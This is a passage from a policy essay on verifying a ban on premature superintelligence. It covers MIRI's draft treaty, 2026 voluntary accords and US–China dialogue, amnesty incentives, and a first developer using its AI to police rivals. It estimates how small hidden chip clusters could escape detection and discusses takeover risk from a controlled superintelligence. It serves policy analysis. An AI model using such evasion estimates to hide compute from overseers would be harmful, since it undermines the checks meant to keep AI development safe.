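Other researchers would reduce the fear that makes states want to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, emphasize resilience for the transition to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. A state that expects to withstand a rival's success has less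 reason to attack, so the rival has less reason to hide. But resilience would help little against a superintelligence that nobody could control.

### A treaty with registers and inspectors

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would make governments responsible for stopping their own companies. The United States and China would lead a coalition and press other countries to join. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium, using principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but MIRI's draft explains in much more detail how governments would check on one another.

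The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could use only methods on an approved list. Within 120 days, governments would have to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could not destroy chips without witnesses. A similar rule would have helped Iraq, which secretly destroyed its biological weapons and then could not convince anyone that it had.

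MIRI's team expects governments to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily. It is unsure about clusters of 1,000 and thinks those of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. At the speed the team assumes, 100 hidden H100s could exceed the proposed treaty's limit on training compute in about four months. That alone would not be a disaster, because developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. The team set the limit low to leave a margin for better training methods, so the treaty's safety depends heavily on whether its ban on research holds.

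That ban covers more efficient training methods, better AI chips, and ways of training outside monitored facilities. To enforce it, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organizations. MIRI's team estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. It concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI, which would be much harder to notice than a large project.

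If a government had credible information about forbidden work in another country, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another country could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, so inspectors would have to rely on good tips.

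The main weakness of this procedure is that a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of an executive council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory, just as the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation under the BWC. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the information that the treaty's technical staff collect and letting each gather its own intelligence. If one country refused an inspection, the other would at least know that something was wrong.

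Military data centers raise a similar problem. The draft allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites and relies more on instruments there, which should make the treaty easier for governments to accept. But it would also give a government that meant to cheat a reason to put its hidden project on a military base. Russia never opened its military laboratories to outside inspectors.

Under the draft treaty, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. Other governments could respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and then by disrupting the work. Keeping chips in declared facilities would make them easier to disable if a member persistently broke the treaty. The draft also includes a process for settling disputes, meant to prevent unnecessary use of force.

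MIRI's team does not claim that the treaty would catch everyone. It says that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Building it would make no sense to leaders who thought that any superintelligence would kill everyone, but a strong suspicion of cheating might be enough to restart the race if they mainly feared domination by a rival.

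### Slower and voluntary approaches

MIRI's team suggests working up to its treaty in stages, starting with measures that build trust and transparency. Several 2026 initiatives were closer to that first stage than to a ban. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Anthropic committed to the first of these steps and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

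Embedded evaluators could reduce the secrecy around open projects. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's second model, a year's delay in seeing a rival's progress allowed a secret lead of six months' work. If evaluators cut that delay to a month, the lead would shrink to about two weeks. But the evaluators would have to share what they learned with rivals or a regulator, and a company could still hide a project from them.

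Later that month, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a White House accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. Companies therefore have little reason to hide their work, but the accord is also unlikely to stop a determined one.

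The United States and China also announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could help with false alarms, because a government that suspects a hidden project could ask about it before doing anything drastic. These arrangements don't require either country to admit inspectors.

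In his article for CEPA, Lewis argues that calls for international AI agreements are premature. He thinks governments must first share a sense of danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, agree that they need to deal with it, and keep the number of participants small. Lewis saw little interest from China or Russia, and warned that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. He also doubts that anyone understands AI well enough to set lasting technical limits. For now, he would rather amend existing treaties such as the BWC.

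The dialogue between Washington and Beijing partly meets Lewis's second condition, though talking about a risk is much easier than accepting limits. His point about technical limits also applies to MIRI's draft. The draft acknowledges that nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and it would let the treaty's technical staff change the thresholds quickly, though either country could veto a change.

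The two sides disagree most about how much harm waiting would do. MIRI's team argues that during a delay, chips will spread more widely, training methods will improve and governments will have time to build secret facilities. If so, an agreement reached only after a frightening incident may come when hidden projects are already much harder to find. But a treaty that governments sign before they share the fear behind it could end up like the BWC, which the Soviet Union joined because it expected no consequences.

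### Making it pay to come forward

These proposals don't have to rely only on punishment. In the earlier hide-or-quit example, the secret project was worth 60 and the expected penalty was 40, so hiding was worth 20 and quitting was worth nothing. If a developer could instead earn 50 from permitted work on declared chips, it would stay in the open, even with the same penalty and chance of discovery.

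MIRI's draft offers benefits of this kind. Members could make and buy AI chips under supervision, while non-members generally could not. Owners could keep running existing AI services, and those who had to move their chips to a larger site could still use them remotely. These benefits would matter a lot to a cloud company or a country that wants AI for its economy, but much less to a government that saw superintelligence as a way to dominate its rivals, because no income from permitted services would be worth as much to it.

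A developer that is already hiding needs a safe way to stop. In the same example, a fine of 20 for confessing would leave it with 30 from permitted work, more than the 20 it can expect from hiding. The 120 days that MIRI's draft allows for registering chips could serve as an amnesty if governments promised not to punish owners for how they got the chips. Without that promise, anyone who registered smuggled chips would be confessing to a crime.

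The draft has some provisions for people who come forward later. A government that discovers a forbidden training run must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with approval. Researchers who accidentally reach a forbidden result could report it through a secure channel. Penalties for forbidden research would be proportional to its severity, which matters because someone who faces the maximum penalty for a small violation has little to lose by committing a large one. But a footnote suggests that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. That might deter people from starting, but it would make confession very difficult for anyone who had already begun.

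Whistleblowers would get more generous treatment. Governments would have to offer them and their families asylum and safe passage, keep their identities secret, and cancel any contract that forbade them to speak. Retaliating against them would violate the treaty. In the earlier example of a three-year project, tripling each person's chance of exposing it would raise the total chance from 45 to about 84 percent if 200 people knew about it, and from 6 to about 16 percent if 20 did. Whistleblower protection would therefore help with small projects, but it is most useful against large ones, which are also the easiest to find by other means.

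One objection to amnesties and benefits is that they reward violators. Developers who obeyed the ban from the start may resent others breaking it and then sharing in the profits. Some developers might even start a secret project to have something to trade. American lawmakers raised a related worry, that paying former Soviet weapons scientists could keep weapons teams together.

A violator can be better off confessing than hiding and still be worse off than a developer that never broke the rules. In the example, obeying is worth 50 to a developer, confessing 30 and hiding 20. A confession also gives inspectors things that a punishment may not, such as the location of chips, the names of suppliers and copies of models.

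This order may not hold if the amnesty stays open forever. Suppose a hidden developer is warned in half of the cases in which investigators would find it, and confesses before they do. Its expected penalty falls from 40 to 22, so hiding is now worth 38, more than confessing at once. Governments could prevent this by setting a firm closing date and refusing amnesty to anyone already under investigation. They would also have to avoid offering better terms as projects advanced, because that would reward waiting, as in Bas and Coe's model.

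Developers must also believe the promise. If a government uses confessions to choose targets for sabotage, or keeps its sanctions in place after a rival has complied, the next developer will have good reason to stay silent. Nobody knows how AI developers would respond to an amnesty, because no ban exists yet.

### Policing by the first developer to succeed

If one developer built a safe advanced AI before anyone else, it could use that AI to find and stop later projects. The AI might search satellite images, chip sales and intercepted messages far faster than human analysts can. The developer could also tolerate missing some projects, because its own AI would probably be well ahead of anything a small hidden project produced. That lead might not protect people from every kind of attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that engineered diseases are much harder to defend against than to create,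 so even a weaker hidden system could do great harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider an American project in the desert to build superintelligence first. They predict that China would see it from space and act before the project succeeded, rather than wait to take orders from whoever controlled the superintelligence. China might attack the project, start its own or do both. Other rivals would also have reason to hurry and to hide their work before there was a superintelligence that could find it.

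Other countries would also have no independent way to judge the winner's claims. MIRI's team warns that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They could call any competitor unsafe, whether or not it was. Outside inspectors could check some of those claims if the winner let them in, but by then it might be impossible to force the winner to do so.
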